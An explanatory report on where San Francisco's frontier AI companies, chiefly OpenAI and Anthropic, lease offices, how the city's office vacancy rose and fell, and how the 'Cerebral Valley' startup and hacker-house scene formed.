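# San Francisco's frontier AI companies: where they are and why they chose the city

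## San Francisco, Silicon Valley and the offices emptied by the pandemic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, have their headquarters in San Francisco, about two miles apart. Many smaller AI companies rent offices in the surrounding districts. Earlier large technology companies, such as Google and Apple, grew thirty to fifty miles to the south, in the suburbs of Silicon Valley, and opened offices in the city later. The AI companies expanded in San Francisco while about a third of its downtown office space was empty.

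A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world at the time. Most AI startups in San Francisco are not frontier labs, because they build products on models that other companies trained. In the United States, the term usually refers to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Google and Meta have their headquarters outside San Francisco, in the Silicon Valley cities of Mountain View and Menlo Park.

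### The city and the valley

San Francisco, roughly seven miles by seven, sits at the tip of a peninsula between the Pacific Ocean and San Francisco Bay. Silicon Valley starts about thirty miles down the peninsula and runs through Palo Alto, Mountain View and Sunnyvale to San Jose, about fifty miles from the city. Two freeways and a commuter railway, Caltrain, connect San Francisco to the valley. "Bay Area" means the whole region, including Oakland across the bay.

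San Francisco's AI companies cluster in the eastern half of the city. Market Street runs diagonally inland from the eastern waterfront, and the Financial District, which has most of the office towers, lies north of it. At the district's northern edge, across Washington Street from the Transamerica Pyramid, are the old brick low-rises of Jackson Square. In *Forget the glass towers*, Christopher Neely (2026), who covers property for the trade publication The Real Deal, describes Jackson Square as the city's oldest business district and counts at least 13 venture capital firms in its roughly two square blocks.

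SoMa, the district south of Market Street, contains Howard Street and Anthropic's offices. OpenAI has its main offices in Mission Bay, a redeveloped stretch of waterfront just south of SoMa. The Mission, an older district of homes, shops and workshops, is southwest of SoMa. Hayes Valley, a mostly residential neighbourhood near City Hall, is west of SoMa. The walk from Jackson Square to Mission Bay takes about an hour.

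Property firms usually draw SoMa's boundary differently, assigning the towers around Howard Street to a "South Financial District" and keeping the name SoMa for the lower buildings further west and south. Readers who don't know this could easily misread Neely's figure of more than 40% office vacancy in SoMa in spring 2026, because Anthropic was filling one Howard Street building after another in the same months.

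### From the valley to the city

In earlier booms, big companies that had started in Silicon Valley, such as Google, Meta and Apple, eventually expanded north, opening offices in San Francisco to reach young employees who preferred city life (Neely, *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, 2026). CoStar's *How Anthropic is growing its office empire in downtown San Francisco* (2026) reports that Google and Facebook dominated the city's office market as tenants during the last technology boom.

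Before 2020, Neely writes, venture capital firms headquartered in San Jose or on the Peninsula also opened offices in SoMa to be near the startups they had funded. SoMa offered large open floors, some nearby housing and a Caltrain station for commuters from the south.

San Francisco also had large technology companies of its own well before the AI boom. Salesforce and Uber started there, and Slack had its headquarters there. The space these companies gave up after 2020 included the buildings that OpenAI and Anthropic took over in 2023. The AI companies started in the city and have since added offices to the south, reversing the earlier pattern.

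### How the offices emptied

Before the pandemic, office space in San Francisco was scarce. The City of San Francisco reported an office vacancy rate of 4.7% in the second quarter of 2019, the lowest on record. It also counted nearly 470,000 people who commuted into the city for work. In 2020 most office workers began working from home, and many technology companies let their employees continue.

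Companies that sent their staff home within a week were still bound by their leases. Office leases commonly run for five or ten years, so a company that signed a ten-year lease in 2018 might owe rent until 2028 on floors that nobody used. Its best option was often a sublease, in which a new tenant rents the space from the existing tenant rather than from the building's owner.

A company with unused space has good reason to sublease it for less than its own rent. If it owes the owner $80 per square foot a year and subleases the space for $45, it loses $35 instead of the full $80. The newcomer gets a discount, often with desks and meeting rooms already in place, but has less security because a sublease cannot outlast the original lease. The owner normally has to approve the sublease too, which takes time. When OpenAI subleased two of Uber's buildings in October 2023, the need for the landlords'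 consent lengthened the negotiations, according to Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI seals deal for San Francisco office space*.

Salesforce bought Slack in mid-2021 and put Slack's ten-storey headquarters at 500 Howard Street on an already crowded sublease market, CoStar reported. By mid-2023 companies were offering nearly 10 million square feet for sublease in the city, according to figures from the property firm Newmark cited in The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026). Landlords with empty floors had to compete with their own tenants' discounted subleases, and rents fell.

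SoMa's offices had depended on the railway to bring in workers. According to Neely, after those workers stopped coming and then returned by car, there were fewer people on the street, restaurants and shops closed, and then residents, startups and investors left.

San Francisco's office vacancy rate reached 33.9% in the third quarter of 2023, a record at the time. According to Mollman, nearly 30 million square feet was available, enough for about 150,000 workers. By comparison, five AI companies, including OpenAI, had leased nearly 620,000 square feet that year.

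The property firm CBRE put the office vacancy rate in downtown San Francisco at 33.9%. For the same quarter, it put the rate at 31.5% in downtown San Jose and 29.7% in downtown Oakland, according to The Real Deal's *Downtown office vacancies hit record highs in SF, San Jose and Oakland* (2023). Empty offices were therefore plentiful across the Bay Area, which weakens any explanation of the AI cluster based on San Francisco's vacancies alone.

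A year later, vacancy reached a new record of 37.3%, according to preliminary CBRE figures reported in The Real Deal's *Office vacancy in San Francisco shoots past 37%, setting new record* (2024).

### The recovery

San Francisco's office vacancy rate, as measured by CBRE, fell from 34.7% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 29.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the largest one-year drop of any major American city, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). The rate fell because companies took more space. Developers in some other cities have reduced vacancy by converting offices into flats, but Cresa's *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Occupiers Guide* (2026) found almost no such conversions in San Francisco.

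Newmark counted 6.4 million square feet leased in the first half of 2026. That number probably covers only January to May, because it came out in mid-June and Newmark's full-year projection of 15.3 million square feet fits five months of data rather than six. CBRE counted 7 million square feet for the full half-year. The two firms agree closely for January to March, when both sets of figures imply a little over 4 million square feet.

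Available sublease space fell quickly, from nearly 10 million square feet in mid-2023 to about 3.4 million in June 2026, according to Newmark. Many startups with fresh venture capital cared more about finding finished offices they could occupy at once than about getting a discount.

Four property data firms have estimated how much of the leasing came from AI companies, and the estimates vary by firm and by the period covered. The earliest, from JLL, appeared in Fortune (2024). CoStar published its own in *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026), and *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) cites one from Cushman & Wakefield.

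| Data firm | Period | AI companies' share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 2023 | roughly 28% of leasing | Fortune |
| CBRE | 2023 to mid-2026 | 30% of all leasing | The Real Deal |
| CoStar | first quarter of 2026 | 45% of new leases | CoStar |
| CoStar | second quarter of 2026 | more than 50% of new leases | CoStar |
| Cushman & Wakefield | published November 2026 | more than a third of leasing | Kaufman |

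These numbers conflict less than they seem to. CoStar found that AI companies' share had risen every quarter since the start of 2025, so an average going back to 2023 should be lower than the latest quarter's share. CoStar also counted only new leases, while a count of all leasing normally includes renewals. Ripple and the accounting firm PwC, which are not AI companies, renewed more than 300,000 square feet between them in 2026, and including renewals of that size lowers the AI share.

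Another figure in circulation, 46%, is the AI share of the office space that technology companies were looking for across 17 American markets, not the AI share of San Francisco's leases. Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, took it from VTS, a company that sells software to landlords.

CBRE credits AI companies with more than three-quarters of the recovery since 2023, measured by net absorption, which is a much larger share than they have of leasing. Net absorption is the change in occupied space, so a company adds nothing to it by renewing a lease but adds a lot by doubling its offices. The biggest lease of spring 2026, however, was signed by the city government, which took 502,082 square feet at 1455 Market Street. That is equal to about half of the quarter's net absorption of 963,980 square feet in CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures* (2026).

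### Why the vacancy figures disagree

In November 2026, the data firm CoStar put San Francisco's office vacancy rate below 20%. Yardi, another data firm, put it at 26.8%, slightly up on the year and the highest of the 25 largest American markets. Kaufman, who compared the two figures, noted that the market appears to be recovering if CoStar's is used, but still in trouble if Yardi's is.

Most of the gap probably comes from which buildings are counted. Yardi counts buildings of 25,000 square feet or more, leaves out owner-occupied ones, and treats empty sublease space as vacant, according to CommercialCafe's *Adaptive-Reuse Conversion Projects on the Rise, Tackling Stubbornly High Office Vacancy Levels*. CoStar usually also includes small buildings and owner-occupied ones, both of which tend to be fuller. An owner-occupied building has no vacancy while the owner uses all of it, and brokers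 in St. Paul, Minnesota, told Twin Cities Business, in *How Empty Is Downtown St. Paul?*, that smaller buildings there had much higher occupancy.

A city's office vacancy rate can depend heavily on which buildings are counted. Suppose a city's large rental buildings contain 80 million square feet, of which 21.4 million are empty. The vacancy rate is 26.8%. If the count also includes 40 million square feet in small and owner-occupied buildings, of which 2 million are empty, the total becomes 23.4 million empty square feet out of 120 million. The rate falls to 19.5%, even though no tenant has moved.

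*Commercial Office Innovation Report* lists American office vacancy in the first half of 2026 as 14.0% according to CoStar, 17.7% according to Yardi and 18.6% according to CBRE. The three firms' estimates for San Francisco fall in the same order, which suggests a lasting difference in method.

The two surveys also seem to cover different areas. CBRE's *San Francisco Office Snapshot* (2025) covers downtown buildings of 10,000 square feet or more, and also excludes owner-occupied ones. Its lower size limit should make its rate lower than Yardi's, but its rate is higher, most likely because the empty towers are downtown. Yardi's San Francisco market seems to extend beyond the city, since CommercialSearch's *After Big Deliveries, San Francisco Office Pipeline Slows*, which uses Yardi's data, included a building in San Mateo, about halfway to Palo Alto.

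A single firm's figures can also jump. Yardi put San Francisco's office vacancy rate at 23.3% in April 2026, in CommercialCafe's *Construction Pipeline Continues to Bottom Out as AI Expansion Adds to Uncertainty*, and at nearly 26% in June. A change in the buildings counted is a more likely explanation than so many tenants leaving during one of the busiest leasing periods in decades, though Yardi's published method doesn't confirm or rule this out. Comparisons between figures from the same firm are the safest, but even these can be unreliable when the rate changes suddenly.

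Vacancy figures can include office space that tenants have leased but not yet moved into. Cushman & Wakefield, which wrote the San Francisco entry in PwC's *Markets to Watch*, put vacancy at 29.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and estimated that it would fall to almost 25% once tenants moved into space they had already leased. Anthropic, for example, has leased a large new headquarters at 300 Howard Street, which it will occupy in stages during 2027.

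### Full towers and empty floors

Every citywide vacancy rate averages buildings in very different condition. In the third quarter of 2026, Cushman & Wakefield found 13.4% of the space vacant in the best downtown towers and 35.2% in the lowest tier. Vacancy in Mission Bay was 8.5%, with asking rents of $125.70 per square foot.

The city's best offices are nearly full. Neely reported that about 5% of what JLL classes as trophy space, typically high floors with a view of the bay and one of its bridges, was vacant in July 2026. Trophy space rented for $140 per square foot, 40% more than a year before, while the citywide average asking rent was $66. The vacant 5% came to roughly 52,000 square feet, which implies a total of only about a million square feet, so a single company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic could fill the whole category.

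Older buildings can do well too. In Jackson Square, where many are a century old, vacancy was 18.5% in spring 2026 and some leases matched the price of trophy space. An owner's finances often hold a building back. New tenants usually expect the owner to pay part of the cost of fitting out a floor, and an owner deep in debt may not have the money. Avison Young's *Undesirable assets continue to inflate San Francisco vacancy*, which sorted the city's larger buildings in 2025, classed some plain ones as desirable because their owners could afford to improve the space and price it competitively.

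In spring 2026, Class B buildings, the grade below the best, accounted for 47% of the quarter's net absorption, according to CBRE, after six quarters in which Class A had led. Demand may have begun to reach the middle of the market, but a single tenant outside the AI industry may also explain the change, because 47% is about 453,000 square feet, less than the city government's lease at 1455 Market Street.

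## The offices of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both had early offices in small buildings about a century old. In late 2023 both signed for large offices that other technology companies no longer needed. Anthropic has since switched mainly to long leases directly with building owners, while OpenAI still subleases most of its San Francisco space. By November 2026 OpenAI had leased about 1.2 million square feet in the city and Anthropic nearly 1 million.

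### OpenAI: from the Mission to Mission Bay

OpenAI started in late 2015 and spent its early years in the Pioneer Building, at 3180 18th Street in the Mission. The building dates from 1902 and began as a factory making trunks for early cars, according to CoStar News' *From OpenAI to Exa Labs, storied San Francisco building remains a magnet* (2026). It has three storeys and 37,100 square feet.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, paid the rent. According to The Real Deal (2024), a person familiar with OpenAI's departure described an agreement less formal than a lease, so OpenAI seems never to have had an ordinary lease there. OpenAI moved out in July 2024, and the next month Musk Industries offered the building for sublease, so a Musk company probably held the lease.

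The same unnamed person said OpenAI left partly because Musk was now running a competitor, xAI. OpenAI denied this and said it had outgrown the building, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Leaves The Headquarters Where Elon Musk Paid Its Rent*. It had certainly needed more room, since it had signed for thirteen times as much space nine months earlier.

That deal, in October 2023, was a sublease of 1455 and 1515 Third Street, two of the four buildings on Uber's headquarters campus in Mission Bay. At 486,600 square feet, it was the city's largest office lease since 2018, Mollman reported. It remained the largest until June 2026, when the city government's lease at 1455 Market Street exceeded it by about 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Hudson Pacific lands SF’s biggest office lease in nearly a decade* (2026).

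In September 2024 OpenAI took the six-storey, 315,000-square-foot former headquarters of the clothing chain Old Navy, at 550 Terry A. Francois Boulevard. (The "350K" in the title of The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco’s Mission Bay* looks like a mistake, since the article gives 315,000.) DivcoWest, a San Francisco property investor, had bought the building from Old Navy's parent company, Gap, in 2022 and planned to refit it for life science companies.

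Reports differ on who OpenAI's landlord is. The Real Deal called the agreement a sublease but said OpenAI agreed the terms with DivcoWest, the owner. Malone Méndez's *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* described it as a lease from Gap. Both accounts could be partly right if Gap remained DivcoWest's tenant after the sale and then sublet to OpenAI.

OpenAI formally opened its Mission Bay headquarters in March 2025. It had 2,000 employees in San Francisco at the time, and its executives promised to double that number, according to The Real Deal (2025). OpenAI was leasing well ahead of its hiring, since the Uber and Old Navy buildings together provided about 400 square feet per employee, or 200 if the number doubled.

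In March 2026 Newmark confirmed that OpenAI had subleased another space, of about 280,000 square feet, from Dropbox at 1800 Owens Street, half a mile from its other offices. Dropbox once filled the whole complex of roughly 750,000 square feet but had already sublet most of it to other companies. Malone Méndez reported that Dropbox planned to leave altogether.

OpenAI expanded beyond Mission Bay with its fourth deal. In November 2026 it leased 115,000 square feet at 475 Sansome Street, a 21-storey tower across from the Transamerica Pyramid, for the hardware business it is building with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. OpenAI had bought Ive's startup, io, which then had about 55 employees, for $6.5 billion in 2025. The new office could hold hundreds, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026). The location makes sense for Ive, who has been acquiring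 historic buildings in neighbouring Jackson Square for his design firm, LoveFrom, since 2023.

These four deals total 1,196,600 square feet, excluding the Pioneer Building, LoveFrom's buildings and several smaller offices that OpenAI had in the Mission in 2024. The Real Deal included those smaller offices when it put OpenAI's total at "nearly 1 million" square feet that September. The two large Mission Bay deals accounted for about 800,000, so the smaller offices may have added as much as 200,000, unless The Real Deal rounded up generously. OpenAI may have since given up the smaller offices. By spring 2026, all of its San Francisco space was in Mission Bay, according to Malone Méndez.

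### Anthropic on Howard Street

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had less than 18,000 square feet at 394 Pacific Avenue in Jackson Square before it subleased Slack's former headquarters at 500 Howard Street in late 2023. The new space was about 240,000 square feet, roughly thirteen times as large. OpenAI's space grew by about the same factor when it moved from the Pioneer Building to Uber's campus.

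Anthropic signed its next lease almost two years later, in September 2025, the month it raised $13 billion from investors. It took about 100,000 square feet across the street at 505 Howard, according to Malone Méndez's *Anthropic expands HQ amid hopes of AI-fueled office rebound*. The accounting firm KPMG and the software company Intuit had also recently moved into the building, both to reduce their office space.

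At the end of January 2026, Anthropic leased the whole of 300 Howard Street, a 25-storey tower two blocks from its headquarters, for 13 years. StubHub and Fitbit had once been tenants, but the tower was empty when Anthropic signed (Malone Méndez, 2026, *Anthropic leases entire office building as AI giant continues SF growth spurt*). The deal included 342 Howard, a small historic building next door that had long housed a restaurant called Town Hall. The owners had been looking for another restaurant to replace it.

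Those owners are the investment firm Blackstone and DivcoWest, which also owns OpenAI's building on Terry A. Francois Boulevard. In April 2025 they reportedly paid $111.3 million for 300 Howard, or about $265 per square foot. DivcoWest had paid $1,130 per square foot for the Old Navy building three years earlier. The comparison is rough because the buildings differ. The 300 Howard price also may not cover the whole tower, since DivcoWest (2025) described Blackstone as buying a joint-control interest. Still, a low purchase price leaves owners more money to renovate, and these owners were upgrading the tower before they had a tenant.

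Three more deals followed within about a week, around the start of April 2026. Anthropic leased three floors at 400 Howard, about 100,000 square feet, in a building that the investment manager BlackRock used to occupy. It took a short-term lease at 405 Howard for another 350 desks. It also agreed with Heitman, the owner of 500 Howard, to replace its sublease from Slack with a long-term direct lease.

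The last of these was a surprise. The Slack sublease and the lease at 505 Howard were both due to end in 2028, and The Real Deal's *Anthropic’s SF leasing spree continues with another 100K sf* explained the deals at 300 and 400 Howard as preparation for that. CoStar also reported that Anthropic was widely expected to leave 500 Howard. Instead, Anthropic will keep its old headquarters and add the new tower.

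Anthropic planned to move staff into 400 Howard in two phases during summer 2026 and will move its headquarters into 300 Howard in phases during 2027. It has also leased a warehouse at 2000 Folsom Street in the Mission, which a city supervisor has opposed, according to *SF Leaders Consider Restricting AI Labs In Industrial Districts* (Maxwell, 2026).

Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1* (2026), lists its principal executive offices at a different address, 548 Market Street, "PMB 90375". PMB stands for private mailbox.

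### The two sizes of 300 Howard

Sources differ on the size of 300 Howard. DivcoWest gave it as 420,000 square feet when it announced the partnership with Blackstone in April 2025, but as 466,000 ten months later when it announced the Anthropic lease (DivcoWest, 2026). WRE News' *AI Firm Anthropic Leases Entire San Francisco Office Tower* (2026) breaks the smaller figure down into about 416,000 square feet of offices and 5,831 of shops.

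DivcoWest gave no reason for the change. The tower had not grown, so the building was most likely remeasured. American office tenants usually pay for "rentable" area, which includes their own rooms and a share of lobbies, corridors and common facilities. Owners can remeasure a building under newer industry rules, which often increases the total. The renovation also included a full floor of shared amenities, which may have changed the calculation.

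Reported sizes for 342 Howard vary even more: DivcoWest gives 18,000 square feet and Malone Méndez 60,000. But their combined totals for the two buildings nearly match, at 484,000 and 480,000. Someone may have subtracted the old figure for the tower from the new total and assigned the remainder to 342 Howard. That would make 18,000 the better figure.

On DivcoWest's numbers, the deal fell just 2,600 square feet short of OpenAI's 2023 sublease from Uber. (Anthropic's New York building, at 330 Hudson Street, also has 466,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). This appears to be a coincidence.)

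### From subleases to long leases

The table lists both companies' known offices in the city, apart from OpenAI's smaller Mission offices and 2000 Folsom Street. Dates are deal dates unless marked otherwise.

| Company | Date | Address | Square feet | Previous occupant | Type of lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | left July 2024 | 3180 18th Street (Pioneer Building) | 37,100 | – | informal; Musk paid the rent |
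| OpenAI | October 2023 | 1455 and 1515 Third Street | 486,600 | Uber | sublease |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 550 Terry A. Francois Boulevard | 315,000 | Old Navy | reported as a sublease |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 1800 Owens Street | about 280,000 | Dropbox | sublease |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | 475 Sansome Street | 115,000 | – | probably direct |
| Anthropic | left late 2023 | 394 Pacific Avenue | under 18,000 | – | – |
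| Anthropic | late 2023 | 500 Howard Street | about 240,000 | Slack | sublease; direct lease agreed April 2026 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 505 Howard Street | about 100,000 | – | lease to 2028 |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 300 Howard Street | 420,000 or 466,000 | StubHub, Fitbit | direct, 13 years |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 342 Howard Street | 18,000 | Town Hall restaurant | direct, with 300 Howard |
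| Anthropic | about April 2026 | 400 Howard Street | about 100,000 | probably BlackRock | probably direct |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | 405 Howard Street | 350 desks | – | short-term |

Both companies took whole buildings from the start, but since 2023 they have changed how long they commit and whom they sign with. The change is large for Anthropic, whose first big office came with an end date that Slack had negotiated years earlier. Its lease at 300 Howard should run until about 2039 or 2040.

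A sublease suited Anthropic in 2023, when it had about 160 employees and couldn't predict how many it would have in five years, and the city was full of discounted, furnished offices. By April 2026 it had just raised another $30 billion and good space was getting scarce, so waiting until 2028 to negotiate over its own headquarters would have been risky. Under the long lease, however, Anthropic would still owe rent if it shrank. Slack, Uber and Dropbox all owed rent on offices they no longer needed.

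OpenAI has changed much less. If the Old Navy building is a sublease, about 90% of the space in its four large deals is subleased, including the Dropbox space it took in 2026. Only the 475 Sansome deal looks like a direct lease, because CBRE represented the building's owners. Unless OpenAI has already made arrangements with the owners in Mission Bay, it will eventually face the same choice Anthropic just faced at 500 Howard.

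### How much space per employee

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the stock-market filing. Its headcount more than doubled in the last nine months of that period, from 2,500 in January 2026.

Kaufman compares this growth with that of the company's offices, from 17,000 square feet for a team of 160 in 2023 to nearly 1 million square feet in late 2026. The latter figure is about right. The Howard Street leases total 924,000 square feet by DivcoWest's figures, and 350 desks at 405 Howard might add another 50,000.

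Dividing space by staff gives 106 square feet per person in 2023 and about 189 in September 2026, an apparent increase of almost 80%. The second number is misleading in two ways.

First, Anthropic's 5,300 employees are spread around the world. In January 2026, 1,300 of its 2,500 employees, or 52%, worked in the Bay Area. If that share held, Anthropic had about 2,750 local employees in September, which raises the ratio to about 364 square feet per local employee. Second, nobody has moved into 300 Howard yet. Excluding that tower and 342 Howard leaves about 516,000 square feet and lowers the ratio to about 188. The two errors cancel out, so the crude figure happens to be close to the corrected one.

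In January, Anthropic's 1,300 local employees shared about 340,000 square feet at 500 and 505 Howard, or 262 square feet each, which is more than the corrected figure. Its offices therefore probably became more crowded during 2026, even as it signed more leases. This conclusion depends on a guess about where new employees work, but it holds unless the local share of employees fell from 52% to about 37% or lower. Crowding would also explain why Anthropic rented 350 extra desks for the short term when it already had an entire tower on the way.

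Staff numbers rise every month, but office space grows one building at a time, so office space per employee will jump again in 2027. The building at 300 Howard has room for about 2,500 people at 188 square feet each, nearly as many as the estimated local workforce in September.

### What the companies say about staying

Anthropic publicly explains its decision to stay in San Francisco mostly by pointing to its roots there. Daniela Amodei, its president, founded the company with her brother Dario, the chief executive, and several colleagues. In a statement that DivcoWest published with the 300 Howard announcement, she said that she and Dario were "born and raised in San Francisco" and that Anthropic was founded there. SFist (2026) noted that both went to Lowell High School, a public school in the city. When the company extended its stay at 500 Howard, a spokesperson told CoStar that the new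 lease would help it plan as it added staff in San Francisco. Bubny's *Anthropic Grows San Francisco Footprint Yet Again* quotes another spokesperson, who described 400 Howard as part of the company's "long-term commitments".

Statements written for a lease announcement are weak evidence of why a company chose a place. The Amodeis grew up in San Francisco, which may well have mattered when Anthropic was small. But that doesn't explain why the company would keep thousands of employees there, and Anthropic didn't mention rents, recruitment or the other labs nearby in its comments on the leases.

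OpenAI's best-known argument is for offices in general. At a conference in San Francisco in 2023, a few months before the Uber deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that one of the technology industry's worst mistakes in a long time was to think that everyone could work remotely forever. He said that startups especially needed people together in person, and that the technology was not yet good enough to replace this. His view helps explain why OpenAI wanted half a million square feet when many technology companies were trying to get rid of office space, but not why it chose Mission Bay over somewhere like Palo Alto.

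## xAI, Scale AI, Databricks and the Hayes Valley startups

Several AI companies associated with San Francisco have weaker ties to the city than OpenAI and Anthropic do. xAI is headquartered in Palo Alto. Scale AI is still in the city but lost its chief executive to Meta, and Databricks is headquartered downtown but leased a larger space in Sunnyvale. The city's AI startup scene takes its nickname, "Cerebral Valley", from Hayes Valley, where many young founders met but few well-known AI companies had offices.

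### xAI

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, but most people still call it xAI.

When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, he already controlled two well-known technology addresses in San Francisco, including Twitter's headquarters on Market Street, a former furniture showroom of about a million square feet. Fortune (2024) reported that X told staff there in August 2024 that they would move to San Jose and to a Palo Alto office shared with xAI.

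The other was OpenAI's old home, the Pioneer Building in the Mission. In 2024 a Musk company offered a sublease there that would run until August 2026, according to CoStar News' *OpenAI Ditches Former San Francisco HQ Space With Ties to Elon Musk* (2024). xAI seems to have used the building for at least part of that time. The Real Deal (2025) reported in October that Musk had kept offices in the Mission, though it didn't link them to any particular company. CoStar News reported in August 2026 that the building had a new tenant, Exa Labs, which makes a search engine for AI programs, so the lease probably ran out that month.

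By October 2025 xAI had its headquarters at 1450 Page Mill Road in Palo Alto, across the road from Tesla's engineering headquarters. It was taking more offices across the car park and had more than 250 open jobs. *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX’s growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's Palo Alto space was approaching 200,000 square feet in June 2026, about a fifth of what Anthropic has leased in San Francisco.

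SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its main offices in Starbase, Texas, so xAI is now the Palo Alto subsidiary of a Texas company. Boswell and colleagues reported that SpaceX told investors it keeps its AI researchers in Palo Alto "to attract and retain top AI research talent". Its large data centres are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and it sells computing power to Anthropic and Google.

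Some Palo Alto residents would like xAI to leave. Liu and Lindberg (2026) report in *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters* that by October 2026, protesters had gathered outside the headquarters every Monday for four months, mainly over Musk's politics and Grok's sexualised images of real people. Although xAI had been in Palo Alto for at least two years, the protesters also objected to what they described as its relocation there, which they said few people had noticed because the building had no sign.

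### Scale AI and Databricks

Scale AI sells the data that other companies use to train and test their models. It pays many contractors to label images, write model answers and judge chatbot output. The company is headquartered in San Francisco, and *San Francisco is the new Silicon Valley* (Donnelly, 2025) lists it among the AI companies clustered around the Mission.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI effort, and Jason Droege, its chief strategy officer, took over. The deal gave Scale's other big customers a reason to leave, because the data a lab orders can reveal what it is working on, and Meta now owned part of the supplier. OpenAI and Google moved to reduce their business with Scale. In July Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff.

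Scale stayed in San Francisco, but a company in Menlo Park now owns nearly half of it and employs its best-known founder.

Databricks sells software that businesses use to store and analyse their data and to build AI tools with it. It has trained its own models but is not usually considered a frontier lab. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, across the bay, founded it in 2013.

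In March 2025 Databricks said it would spend more than $1 billion in San Francisco over three years. It planned a new headquarters of about 150,000 square feet at One Sansome Street, in the Financial District, and promised to hold its annual conference in the city until 2030. Most of the money would normally go on salaries, rent and similar costs that a growing company has to pay somewhere, so the pledge is probably less generous than it sounds. It still shows that Databricks expected to keep hiring in the city.

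Four months later, Databricks leased 305,000 square feet in Sunnyvale (Malone Méndez, 2026), about twice the size of the planned headquarters. Databricks has a good claim to be a San Francisco company, but much of its growth could take place in Silicon Valley.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Zyphra

Thinking Machines Lab is more clearly a San Francisco company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in early 2025 to develop AI models and tools for adapting them. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reported in August that the company had leased all 72,500 square feet of 2300 Harrison Street, in the Mission. The building is a few blocks from the Pioneer Building and about twice its size.

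A year later Thinking Machines Lab, valued at $12 billion, took 22,000 square feet for its first New York office (Davis, 2026, *AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab Takes 22K SF at 79 Fifth Avenue*). Its Harrison Street building is more than three times as large.

Zyphra, another young company that trains its own models, decided in early 2026 to move in the opposite direction to xAI, from Palo Alto to Salesforce Tower, San Francisco's tallest building (The Real Deal, 2026).

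### How Hayes Valley became "Cerebral Valley"

On 9 January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Amber Yang, a young investor at the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, posted on Twitter that San Franciscans had started calling Hayes Valley "Cerebral Valley" because the city's AI groups and shared houses for programmers were all there. She added that AI demanded so much in-person contact that anyone outside San Francisco was at a disadvantage. Morris (2023) reports in *Silicon Valley is old news. Welcome to ‘Cerebral Valley’* that Yang later implied the post was partly a joke. By the end of the month, though, the name seemed to be sticking.

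Yang's post presented the name as already in use, so she may only have made it famous, though she is often credited with inventing it.

The timing helped because Google, Meta and other large companies were laying off skilled staff, some of whom wanted to start companies. People were also eager to meet in person again after the pandemic, and a small team could now build a product on someone else's model. In March the journalist Eric Newcomer and the startup Volley held a "Cerebral Valley AI Summit" in the neighbourhood. In April Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that Hayes Valley had become Cerebral Valley that year.

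Others made fun of the name or questioned the geography. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, some people preferred "Bayes Valley", after the statistician Thomas Bayes, because modern AI relies so heavily on statistics. The newsletter also cites Liz Lindqwister of the San Francisco Standard, who pointed out that the houses were mostly in Alamo Square and the Lower Haight, just west of Hayes Valley.

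Lindqwister's correction depends partly on where Hayes Valley ends, which San Franciscans disagree about. The city's association of estate agents includes the whole Lower Haight in Hayes Valley, while the neighbourhood association draws tighter boundaries. Alamo Square is outside both sets of boundaries.

### How a hacker house works

A hacker house is a shared home where programmers or startup founders live and work together. "Hacker" here means a keen programmer. Many residents are founders who have just finished Y Combinator's programme, according to the startup magazine Maddyness. Arrangements vary, but most houses follow one of two models.

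In an ordinary shared house, the residents pay the rent. An organiser or the existing residents choose new people, usually based on what they are building and whether they would get on with everyone else. People can stay for a few months or for years. Nobody gets shares in anyone's company, although investors often come to the dinners and demonstrations looking for companies to back.

The other model is a residential investment programme. The organisers select whole teams, house and feed them for about three months, and invest in their companies. Suppose they invest $500,000 for 5% of a startup. If it fails, they lose that money and whatever they spent on rent and food. If a buyer later pays $1 billion for it, their share is worth $50 million, or less if the startup has issued more shares since. One big success can pay for many failures, so the organisers can afford to let the founders live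 there free.

HF0, short for Hacker Fellowship Zero, follows this second model. It takes around ten teams at a time for twelve weeks and became known for housing them in the Archbishop's Mansion, a large old house on Alamo Square. Staff cook and clean so that the founders can spend nearly all their time working.

Genesis House, with 21 bedrooms, was reportedly the largest of the hacker houses in early 2023. Morris reported that its founders set it up in March 2021 as a place to work and make friends. That was more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, so such houses predated the AI boom, though the boom changed what people in them were building.

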